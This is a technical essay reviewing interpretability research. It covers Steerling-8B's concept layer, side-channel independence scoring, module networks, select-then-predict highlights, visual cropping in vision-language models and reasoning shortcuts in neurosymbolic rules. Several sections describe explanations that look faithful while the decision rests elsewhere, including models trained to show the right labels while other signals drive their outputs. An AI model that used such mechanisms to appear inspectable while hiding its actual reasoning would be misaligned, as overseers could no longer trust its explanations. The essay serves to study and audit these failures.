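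*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, in which the output depended on *k̂* + *û* alone. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in smaller models, the one without a residual did clearly worse. It scored about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, against 36 per cent for the design with a residual. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual.

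### What the sum leaves out

The table does not explain the activations it starts from. The transformer's 32 layers compute the 0.5 for "Risk and Danger", and they are as opaque as those of any other language model. The concept layer contains only about 4 per cent of the parameters. If the model recommended 500 milligrams of a drug where 50 was right, the sum might show that a concept for medication raised the score of the wrong number, but it would not show how the transformer arrived at that number.

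Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers specified questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable. They also offer a way to estimate which words of the prompt mattered, by gradually moving each word's representation from the "hidden token" marker to its actual value and adding up the effect on the score. This method connects the prompt to the output but does not show the steps between them.

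The discovered concepts raise a further problem because nobody named them in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that researchers look at the tokens whose scores a concept raises most. If these tokens share a recognisable theme, such as British spellings or words for "you" in six languages, the researchers name the concept after it. The name therefore describes which tokens the concept promotes, not which inputs activate it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favour" might respond to earlier British spellings or to any mention of London, and it would get the same name in either case.

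Guide Labs found the discovered concepts somewhat less coherent than the supervised ones on measures computed from the model. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, but its ratings were based on each concept's top tokens and name, so they don't test what activates the concept.

### The company's measurements

Guide Labs reported in February that the concept layer supplies over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores. Madsen and colleagues later gave a figure of 87.6 per cent for the finished model, using this formula:

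share = (|*k̂*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>|) / (|*k̂*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>| + |*ε*·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>|)

In the savings example, the share is 4.0/4.5, or 89 per cent, for "diversify" and 4.2/4.3, or 98 per cent, for "wait". The concepts alone give "wait" the higher score, 4.2 to 4.0, but the small residual reverses the choice. A high share therefore does not show that the concepts caused the model's choice of token. The share can also include contributions that have no effect, since adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also combines supervised and discovered concepts. In the example, the two concepts named before training supply only 2.2 of the 4.5 points for "diversify", or 49 per cent.

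Madsen and colleagues trained transformers of 10 million to 5 billion parameters with and without the concept layer to see whether it becomes a burden in larger models. They found that the layer had a small disadvantage that stayed constant with scale. Four measures of interpretability improved with more computation, including the contribution share and the accuracy with which the model detects labelled concepts. The fitted curves explained only 50 to 73 per cent of the variation between models, and they predicted a contribution share of 91.9 per cent for Steerling-8B, about four points too high.

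Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size range from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent, but their developers trained them on different data and with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison with and without the layer is therefore better evidence of how much the layer lowers performance.

### Steering with concepts

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the concepts as controls that users can add, remove and combine without changing the prompt. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state from a chosen transformer layer onwards. A language model scored the resulting text for the presence of the concept and for quality, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

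| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering brought out the concept but damaged the text, and roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model's training had never included such injections, so they added short training phases in which the model had to activate the injected concept and produce words typical of it. In a separate comparison with otherwise identical training, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19. Steering now works about as well as describing the concept in the prompt did before the extra training.

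The exact sum cannot predict the results of this kind of steering, because the altered hidden state passes through more transformer layers before it reaches the concept layer. Suppression also departs from the sum. The name "publishing" described only part of what one concept's vector did. Subtracting that concept lowered the scores of words like "publisher", as intended, but raised the scores of unrelated words like "breakpoint", which the concept had been lowering. Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions.

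Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) used concept edits to reduce the share of harmful answers from 80 to 29 per cent on prompts about topics such as weapons and self-harm. This was better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, although the fine-tuned model was a different one, LLaMA-8B.

Some edits suppressed concepts active in the harmful answer. Others copied the whole activation pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". Copying a refusal shows that the concept layer can control the output, but it doesn't identify which concept caused the harmful answer. All the test prompts came from harmful categories, so the result also doesn't show how often the edits would spoil harmless answers.

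### Measuring dependence on the side channel

A more direct way to test the residual is to remove it and see whether the model still makes the same choice. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, turn this into a number, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). For each input *x*, the model makes its normal prediction *y*<sub>*x*</sub>. It then makes a second prediction *ȳ*<sub>*x*</sub>, for which the side channel no longer depends on *x*. In the simplest version, this second prediction averages over the side-channel values from the training data. The score is the proportion of inputs on which the two agree:

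SIS = E<sub>*x*</sub>[**1**(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> = *ȳ*<sub>*x*</sub>)]

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they don't. If 600 of 1,000 test predictions match, the estimate is 60 per cent. The statistical bound that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, not the 2 points in their own example.

Debot and Marra tested image models on two tasks, recognising attributes of celebrities' faces and adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, including some on the addition task, where the concepts (the digits) are enough to work out the answer without the side channel. They then added a training penalty for differences between the two predictions. With this penalty, models with a flexible head learned to add accurately without the side channel. On the faces, a model with a linear head lost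 only 0.19 points of accuracy (84.75 against 84.94 per cent), and the largest weights for predicting "young" moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

On the addition task, linear heads could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. To see why in a simpler case, suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can separate "yes" from "no", so the side channel has to supply the combination. Steerling-8B also has a linear path from concepts to tokens, so it may need its discovered concepts or its residual for such combinations, even where the supervised concepts contain all the relevant information.

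For Steerling-8B, SIS would measure whether the residual changes the choice, which the contribution share does not. Suppose a fixed residual contributed 0.2 to both tokens in the savings example. "Wait" would then win by 4.4 to 4.2, and the position would count as a disagreement despite the shares of 89 and 98 per cent. Guide Labs ran a related test by removing the residual from the trained model, and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a benchmark average can hide changes, because accuracy stays the same if five answers become right and five become wrong. SIS would count those changes as ten disagreements.

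A second version of the test could also fix the discovered concepts, since Debot and Marra treat unsupervised concepts as part of the side channel. It would measure how often the supervised concepts are enough on their own. Neither version would detect leakage inside the supervised activations. A high score could also hide rare but important changes, because most tokens are easy to predict and the score would weight them all equally, whether the token lost is a "not" or a comma.

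### Labels without causal force

A short post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the training method. If training rewards activations for matching labels, the model may learn to display the right labels while something else produces its decisions. The post calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

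Concept labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss combines the activations *k*<sub>*c*,*t*</sub> of a concept *c* at all the tokens *t* of a passage into one probability that the concept is present, 1 − ∏(1 − *k*<sub>*c*,*t*</sub>). This probability is 0.95 if the activation is 0.95 at a single comma and 0 everywhere else, and also if it is about 0.03 at each of 100 tokens. Both patterns would satisfy the loss for a passage labelled "investing", even if the concept had little influence on the words about investing.

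The strongest form of the objection fails, however, because the activations are terms in the token score. If someone changes an activation by *δ* and holds the other terms fixed, the score changes by exactly *δ*(*K*<sub>*i*</sub>·*W*<sub>*y*</sub>). The other terms must be held fixed because software that recomputed the residual after the edit would cancel the change. The suppression and steering results also show that edits to concepts can alter whole texts.

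A weaker form of the objection still holds. The concepts responded poorly to injection until Madsen and colleagues trained the model to respond, by rewarding words typical of a concept whenever its vector was injected. Good steering scores after such training show that the vectors work as controls, but not that the same concepts were responsible for the model's answers when no vector was injected.

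Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Steerling-8B independently of the company in *Interpretability without actionability*. They replaced the model's predicted activations with chosen target values, and tried other methods on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model. They concluded that such methods cannot correct a model's errors, even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. Their paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues class only about 8 per cent as medical, so the layer may have contained fewer relevant concepts than the paper implies.

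### How many checkpoints an audit needs

Even a layer of faithful concepts would leave the transformer opaque. Yang argued in September 2026 that a few readable points are both necessary and sufficient for an audit, in which case this opacity might not matter. With only readable inputs and outputs, an auditor can reject a bad answer but cannot find the step that produced it. Yang also considers a single concept layer insufficient, because it captures only one moment in a process of many steps, and so asks for several checkpoints.

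Yang supports this with a mathematical result that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into simple parts, each depending on few inputs. The result does not show that a trained transformer follows such a breakdown, or that the parts would correspond to concepts with names. Yang also cites the experiments by Basu and colleagues as evidence that one layer is too few. A failure at one layer fits that claim, but it doesn't show that three or four would succeed.

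The number of checkpoints needed also depends on the purpose of the audit. One check on the amount is enough to stop an excessive refund, as long as no payment can bypass it. Finding out why a model proposed that amount requires readable steps that the computation has to pass through. Steerling-8B runs its concept layer again for every block of text, but these runs don't form a complete series of such steps, because each new block also reads stored internal states of the transformer from earlier blocks, and those states never pass through the concept layer.

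## Modular networks whose parts do not do what their names say

Yang's call for several readable checkpoints has a precedent in neural module networks, a design from 2016 that gives a readable output at every step. A parser turns a sentence into a short program, and a small neural network, or module, carries out each operation. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

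"Find" should mark every dog in the picture, and "filter" should keep only the black ones. The program then checks whether the two counts are equal.

Two papers from 2020 tested whether the parts of neural module networks and select-then-predict text classifiers did what readers would expect, and found failures in both. Select-then-predict classifiers highlight some words and base the prediction on those alone. Both kinds of system are now mainly of historical interest because large pretrained models have taken over most of their tasks, but researchers have since found similar failures in systems built on large models.

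### Comparing the modules with their names

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measures module-wise faithfulness, or how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name, on two tasks. In NLVR2, a model sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence describes them correctly. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and modules such as "find" give each box a probability. In DROP, a model answers questions about a passage, and the modules give probabilities to words instead of boxes.

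People marked the correct module outputs for 536 image examples and 215 text examples. The researchers supplied the correct program for each example, so parsing mistakes could not lower the modules' scores.

The basic image model learned its task only from the correct final answers. It judged 71.2 per cent of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7 per cent). But its modules mostly failed to mark the right objects. Their F1 score, which combines the share of marked boxes that were correct with the share of correct objects that were marked, averaged 0.11, when the maximum possible with the detector's boxes was 0.89.

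In one example, the sentence was "All the dogs are black" and one dog was not. The model correctly answered "false", although "find[dogs]" had missed a dog. Subramanian and colleagues explain that "find" was selecting only black dogs, which was the job of "filter". Someone who read the program and counted the marked boxes would have found equal numbers of dogs and black dogs, and so would have wrongly predicted that the model would answer "true".

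The cause is weak feedback. A single "true" or "false" trains a whole chain of modules, and any division of labour that produces the right answer gives a low training loss. Rules over learned symbols have the same problem.

### Why a simple counter helps

How the modules divide the work depends heavily on the counting module. The basic model's counter receives the visual features of the boxes, weighted by the probabilities from the previous module, and passes them through a small network. Since the features describe what each box contains, the counter can learn to recognise the dogs itself. In one case, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three. When the answer is already correct, training does little to correct "find".

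The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities, Σ*p*<sub>*i*</sub>. It has no parameters and never receives the visual features, so any error in the count directly trains the earlier modules. However, it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each as one dog. A third counter, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. None of these counters guarantees that "find" marks dogs, because a count of three would also be correct if it had marked three cats.

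Subramanian and colleagues made two further fixes. A language network's representation of "car" in the phrase "red car" also includes information about "red", so "find[car]" can learn to look only for red cars. To prevent this, they hid the other words from the module. They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", for which the correct boxes were available.

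| Image model | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter (basic model) | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Merging counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Merging counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Merging counter, both repairs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most faithful model lost 2.5 points of accuracy and still reached only about half the maximum faithfulness score. The scores depend on how strictly boxes must match the correct objects. With no penalty for boxes that partly overlapped a correct object, the basic model scored 0.25 and the fully repaired one 0.62. Rare objects remained difficult, with an average score of 0.71 for "find[dogs]" but 0.05 for safety pins.

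For text, the researchers measured how much probability each module gave to the correct words. The score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so 0 is perfect and a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3. Training some modules directly on the numbers and dates they should find lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5. It did not make the answers worse, as they scored 65.7 on DROP's 100-point scale with this training and 65.3 without it.

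Some questions don't fit any program, so Subramanian and colleagues also tried a module called "extract-answer", which predicts the answer directly from the passage. In models that learned without example programs, it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5. A reader can see when a program consists of "extract-answer" alone. But the module also makes other programs less faithful, because a question answered this way doesn't train the named modules, while the shared text network learns to do the reasoning internally.

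Faithful modules, meaning those that do what their names say, sometimes help a model answer new kinds of question. In one test, a text model was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Training its modules directly raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, however, the least faithful model tended to generalise best, so developers can't rely on accuracy tests to reveal which modules are faithful.

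### Highlights that reveal the answer

A select-then-predict classifier also has a readable intermediate step. A selector network takes the text *x* and produces a highlight *h* = *m*<sub>s</sub>(*x*), a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to hide. A predictor network then computes the answer *m*<sub>p</sub>(*h* ⊙ *x*) from the remaining words. Researchers called such highlights faithful because the predictor provably receives no other words.

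Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that a selector can convey the answer through which words it picks. For example, it could highlight words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the predictor could use the position and ignore the words. To test for such signals, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the selector's pattern of 1s and 0s alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for three designs. Lei's and Bastings's designs train the selector and predictor together, while FRESH trains them one after the other. A dash means that training failed.

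| Texts | Chance | Lei, 2016 | Bastings, 2019 | FRESH, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics (20News) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Electronics reviews (Elec) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

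All the results are above chance, though the 33.5 for medical trials is only just above it. Beating chance is weak evidence, because the pattern also reveals the text's length, which alone may hint at the topic. In a second, better-controlled experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg guessed the decision from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words, first in the full text and then in the highlighted part. On the news articles, the full text's counts gave 41.4 per cent, the same as Lei's highlight pattern. Counts from the highlights did better than counts from the full text on every collection they tested, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. This suggests a real but modest signal. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, it shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the signal, not that the predictor does use it.

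Later theory confirmed that the problem is general. *Hide&Seek* (2026) recounts a 2021 proof by Jethani and colleagues for selectors and predictors trained together. If a text has at least as many words as there are classes, the selector can reserve one position for each class and highlight only the word in the position for its chosen class. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selector as free of label leakage if, given the chosen words, knowing that the selector chose them doesn't change the probability of any label. Joint training on the final label is still used, for example in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025).

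### Accurate explanations that readers misunderstand

A highlight can mislead even if the predictor uses the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" usually appears in negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples to highlight words that people would cite. It highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the output would have been "positive". The highlight suggests that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint, when in fact the country's name determined the output.

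The predictor saw only "disappointed", so the explanation is causally accurate about that step. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it still misleads, because people interpreting behaviour follow the chain of causes and also attribute a purpose to each part, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty".

Readers may reasonably take a highlight for a summary, prepared before a decision, or for evidence, selected to support a decision already made. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. The highlight comes before the predictor's decision, so it isn't evidence for that decision. But training on the final label allows the selector to predict a class first and then choose words that fit it, so the highlight isn't a neutral summary either. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same analysis to module networks. The program correctly shows which module ran on which input, but the name "find" leads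 readers to expect something the module doesn't do.

Every readable explanation of a large network leaves something out. The highlight leaves out how the selector chose the words, so one could call it simply an incomplete causal account. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would expose this omission without any theory of purpose, but the argument about purpose helps to identify which omissions matter, namely those that readers will fill in wrongly.

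### Selecting evidence after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order in a scheme called predict-select-verify. The predictor first decides from the full text, *ŷ* = *m*<sub>p</sub>(*x*). The selector then looks for a highlight, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlighted words alone, *m*<sub>p</sub>(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*. The highlight is then evidence for an earlier decision. The scheme doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models made up to three times as many errors as similar models that read the full text.

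The scheme stops the selector from influencing the decision, but it doesn't show what the decision was based on. In the film review, the predictor could answer "negative" because of "Iran", the selector could select "disappointed", and the check would succeed if that word alone also produced "negative". The reader would again be misled. The original decision now comes from an opaque network that reads every word, so the highlight is an explanation after the fact. The check guarantees that the highlighted words are enough to produce the same answer.

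Many highlights can pass this check, including trivial ones such as the single word "nice" in a long positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a contrast, in which the user names another class and highlights words that seem to support it. If the predictor assigns those words alone to the other class, the system searches for the shortest extension of the highlight that restores the original decision.

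Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate this on a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's profits. The model had classified it as science and technology instead of business. From the body of the article alone, the predictor predicted "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the answer. This is more informative than a plain highlight because it is an intervention and gives a developer something specific to fix. The method might also uncover "Iran" in the film review, but "disappointed" would be an equally short extension. They illustrate the method with examples and don't test whether it helps users.

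### Programs and agents that call large models

Successors of module networks, such as VisProg and ViperGPT (both 2023), use a language model to write the program and large pretrained vision models to carry out the steps. The 2025 survey *Explain Before You Answer* repeats the older claim that intermediate outputs show how the system reached its decision. If the vision models are already trained for their own tasks, training cannot redistribute the work among them, which removes one cause of the earlier failure.

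The vision models that VisProg's programs call can still be wrong. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three image collections and traced most errors to the vision models and very few to the programs. In one case, the program queried a model on whether a laptop was made of plastic, and the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69, which made the final answer wrong. A reader can find such an error in the program's trace.

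A program can give the correct answer even when its reasoning is wrong. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs that had answered correctly, all written by CodeLlama-7B, a fairly small language model. About a third of the programs were wrong. For instance, a program that only looks for a car will correctly answer "Is there a red car?" whenever the car is red. The researchers generated test images with known answers and chose the program that passed the most tests, which reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40 per cent. Anyone can read a faulty program, which isn't true of a module that has taken on another's work.

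Newer vision-language models often work without a fixed program. They write out their reasoning and can crop and enlarge part of the image before they answer. This record suggests that the model looked at a detail and based its answer on it. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops showed an object from the question. Only 57 per cent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's had such a crop. The team's own model, CodeV, which they trained with a reward for relevant crops, reached about 80 per cent.

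A relevant crop may still have no influence on the answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the crops with the wrong parts of the image. This lowered accuracy on V\* by 1.0 point for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, whereas inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training rewards that encourage a model to crop but don't check what the crop shows. When Hou and colleagues substituted random crops, even CodeV changed its answer in only 8.9 per cent of cases, although it often changed its reasoning and next step.

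Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, found much larger effects in other models. The table shows the models' accuracy on V\* with no crops, normal crops and random crops, and how often they reached the call limit with random crops.

| Model | No cropping | Normal crops | Random crops | Reached limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
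| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

The last three models clearly respond to what the crops show. But losing useful evidence can't explain the whole drop, since Mini-o3 reaches 82.3 per cent with no crops. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept requesting another until they ran out of calls. When Wang and colleagues forced them to answer then, accuracy recovered only partly.

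Wang and colleagues also measured how much a single call changed the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. For DeepEyes, this preference rose by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so most of the apparent benefit came from making the call and receiving an image, whatever it showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the preference rose by 0.20 after a real crop and by almost zero after a random one.

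Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, use a similar comparison as a training signal. A call counts as useful only if the real crop makes the correct answer more likely than both answering immediately and seeing random crops. By this standard, 47 to 84 per cent of released models' calls were spurious, averaged over three sets of questions. Peng and colleagues rewarded useful calls when the final answer was correct and slightly penalised all other calls. Their model's spurious-call rate fell to 31 to 36 per cent, and it was 6 to 9 points more accurate than a version trained only on final answers.

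The remaining third isn't all misleading, because the measure also rejects crops that show the right object but only confirm what the model could already tell from the full image. But in the record, such a crop looks the same as one that decided the answer.

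## Driving rules over learned symbols that can take the wrong meaning

A neurosymbolic predictor uses a neural network to recognise named facts in its input and a hand-written logical rule to turn those facts into a decision. Training can change what the facts mean, even though it cannot change the rule.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain this problem with a self-driving car in their review, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The car's engineers write the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go" and train the car on dashcam pictures labelled "stop" or "go". They don't label the pedestrians and the lights, because labelling every fact in every picture is expensive.

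### Why the loss cannot tell the symbols apart

The network, or concept extractor, gives each picture two probabilities, *p* for the symbol "pedestrian" and *r* for "red light". The inference layer then applies the rule. It adds up the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that lead to "stop", which are all of them except "neither":

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose a picture shows a red light and no pedestrian, and the extractor outputs *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.9. Then P(stop) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The logarithmic loss for the correct label, "stop", is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the extractor had output *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, the loss would be the same, so training does not favor the extractor whose symbols match their names.

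The second extractor has learned a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding that still satisfies the rule and gives the right labels.

A car that has learned a shortcut can pass most of an auditor's tests. Its decision depends on the picture only through the two symbols, so there is no side channel. If an operator sets "pedestrian" to true, the car stops, as it should. An auditor can find the fault only by comparing the symbols with the actual street.

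### Counting the shortcuts

To count the shortcuts, we assume that training succeeds perfectly and that each road situation always produces the same symbols. The table shows three of the possible mappings from situations to symbols.

| Situation | Label | Intended symbols | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian | red light | red light |
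| Red light only | stop | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | stop | both | both | red light |

An empty road must map to "neither", the only combination that leads to "go". Each of the other three situations can map to any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings get every label right, and only one of them is intended.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derived the general formula. If *n*<sub>*y*</sub> symbol combinations lead to the label *y*, the number of mappings is

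∏<sub>*y*</sub> *n*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>*n*<sub>*y*</sub></sup>

For the driving rule, the formula gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27, which matches the count by hand. This total includes the intended mapping, which the 2026 review subtracts, so its count would be 26. The formula assumes that the training data cover every situation and that the network can learn any mapping.

Labelling the symbols themselves reduces the number of mappings. If annotators label both symbols in *ν*<sub>*y*</sub> of the situations that lead to *y*, the exponent falls to *n*<sub>*y*</sub> − *ν*<sub>*y*</sub>. Labelling the pictures that show only a pedestrian therefore leaves 3² = 9 mappings.

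Restricting the network can do more. Suppose "pedestrian" can depend only on whether a pedestrian is there, and "red light" only on the traffic light. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that no compact formula counts the possible mappings in this case, but in this example they are easy to count. An empty road must switch both symbols off. A lone pedestrian must then switch on "pedestrian", because "red light" cannot respond to people, and a lone red light must likewise switch on "red light", so only the intended mapping remains.

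The number of mappings grows quickly in larger tasks. If a network takes two handwritten digits together as input and learns only from their sum, the formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>78</sup> mappings. These counts show how little the labels alone determine the mapping, but they are not probabilities, since training doesn't sample the mappings at random.

### A new rule and a formal proof

A shortcut does no harm if a team needs only correct "stop" and "go" decisions under the original rule, but even under that rule the explanations are wrong. With the merged mapping, the car stops for a pedestrian and its record lists a red light as the reason.

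The danger appears when someone reuses the symbols. Suppose engineers install the trained extractor in an ambulance with a new rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the merged mapping turns "red light" on and leaves "pedestrian" off, so the new rule gives "go" and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. This happens even though the new rule is correct and the extractor had a perfect record under the old one.

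Of the 27 mappings, 15 lead to this outcome in at least one situation. Labeling the pedestrian-only pictures leaves 9 mappings, 3 of which still lead to it. In those three, the ambulance stops for a pedestrian at a green light but not at a red light, because the labels never covered a pedestrian and a red light together.

Formal verification doesn't catch the error. Suppose an engineer proves that the original car stops whenever "pedestrian" is on. This follows from the rule alone, so it is true for all 27 mappings, including the merged one, in which "pedestrian" never switches on. In neuro-symbolic verification, engineers use a trained extractor to define "pedestrian" and then prove that another network obeys a rule about pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 review that a wrong extractor changes the meaning of the property being proved. The proof does rule out accidents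 caused by decisions that contradict the symbols, but someone still has to test the symbols against real streets.

### Four causes

In their 2023 analysis of the causes, Marconato and colleagues write the count in a more general form, which also covers incomplete data and restricted networks:

Σ<sub>*α* ∈ *A*</sub> **1**[*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data]

Here *g* is the true situation, *α* is a mapping from situations to symbols, *β* is the rule, and *A* is the set of mappings the network can learn. The sum counts the mappings that give the right label throughout training. Each cause corresponds to a part of this expression.

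The first is the rule *β*, "pedestrian or red light", which treats its two symbols alike and gives three of their four combinations the same label. If the car responded differently to each of the four situations, every label would identify one combination, and only the intended mapping would remain possible.

The data matter because the condition applies only to situations that occur in training. Suppose pedestrians in the training pictures cross only when the car has a red light. The network can then map the unseen situation, a pedestrian without a red light, to any of the four combinations, which raises the count from 27 to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Even separate extractors leave two possible mappings. In the unwanted one, "pedestrian" never switches on, so the car will drive at anyone who crosses when the car has a green light. More data would help here, but all 27 original mappings remain possible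 even with a complete training set.

The loss determines which mappings count as successful. If it rewards only correct labels, all 27 do, but an additional penalty can exclude some. The last cause is the model family *A*. A flexible network that takes the whole picture as input can learn any mapping, including one in which people in the picture activate the symbol "red light".

### Measured accuracy on digits and driving scenes

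The count shows which shortcuts are possible, and the same 2023 study tested whether three well-known systems learn them. DeepProbLog computes the label from the symbols with probabilistic logic, as in the driving example. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Semantic Loss predicts the label with another neural layer and uses the rule only as a training penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the label follows from the symbols.

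In the first test, researchers trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using all 100 possible pairs. They kept only the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 82.9 and 100 per cent of these had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. None learned one when the same network read each digit separately.

Reading the digits separately stopped working when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, each with two even digits or two odd digits. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, in either order. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all of these sums right even though it misreads every digit. The odd digits allow a similar error.

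The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, first for the digits and then for the sums. The "spread" penalty discourages a network from using only a few of the ten digit values.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 / 85.1 | 0.2 / 99.3 | 0.3 / 98.1 |
| With reconstruction | 0.1 / 79.8 | 0.1 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 76.3 |
| With labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 / 84.9 | 21.5 / 99.3 | 0.2 / 98.1 |
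| With labels and spread | 88.0 / 91.9 | 41.5 / 99.4 | 98.6 / 98.2 |
| With all three | 96.2 / 95.4 | 47.2 / 99.5 | 98.5 / 98.1 |

With training on sums only, two of the systems were almost perfect at adding digits that they could hardly ever identify.

The researchers ran a realistic test on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with labels for four actions, such as "stop" and "turn left", and 21 concepts. They chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions obey the safety rules.

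| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and spread | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, and spread | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
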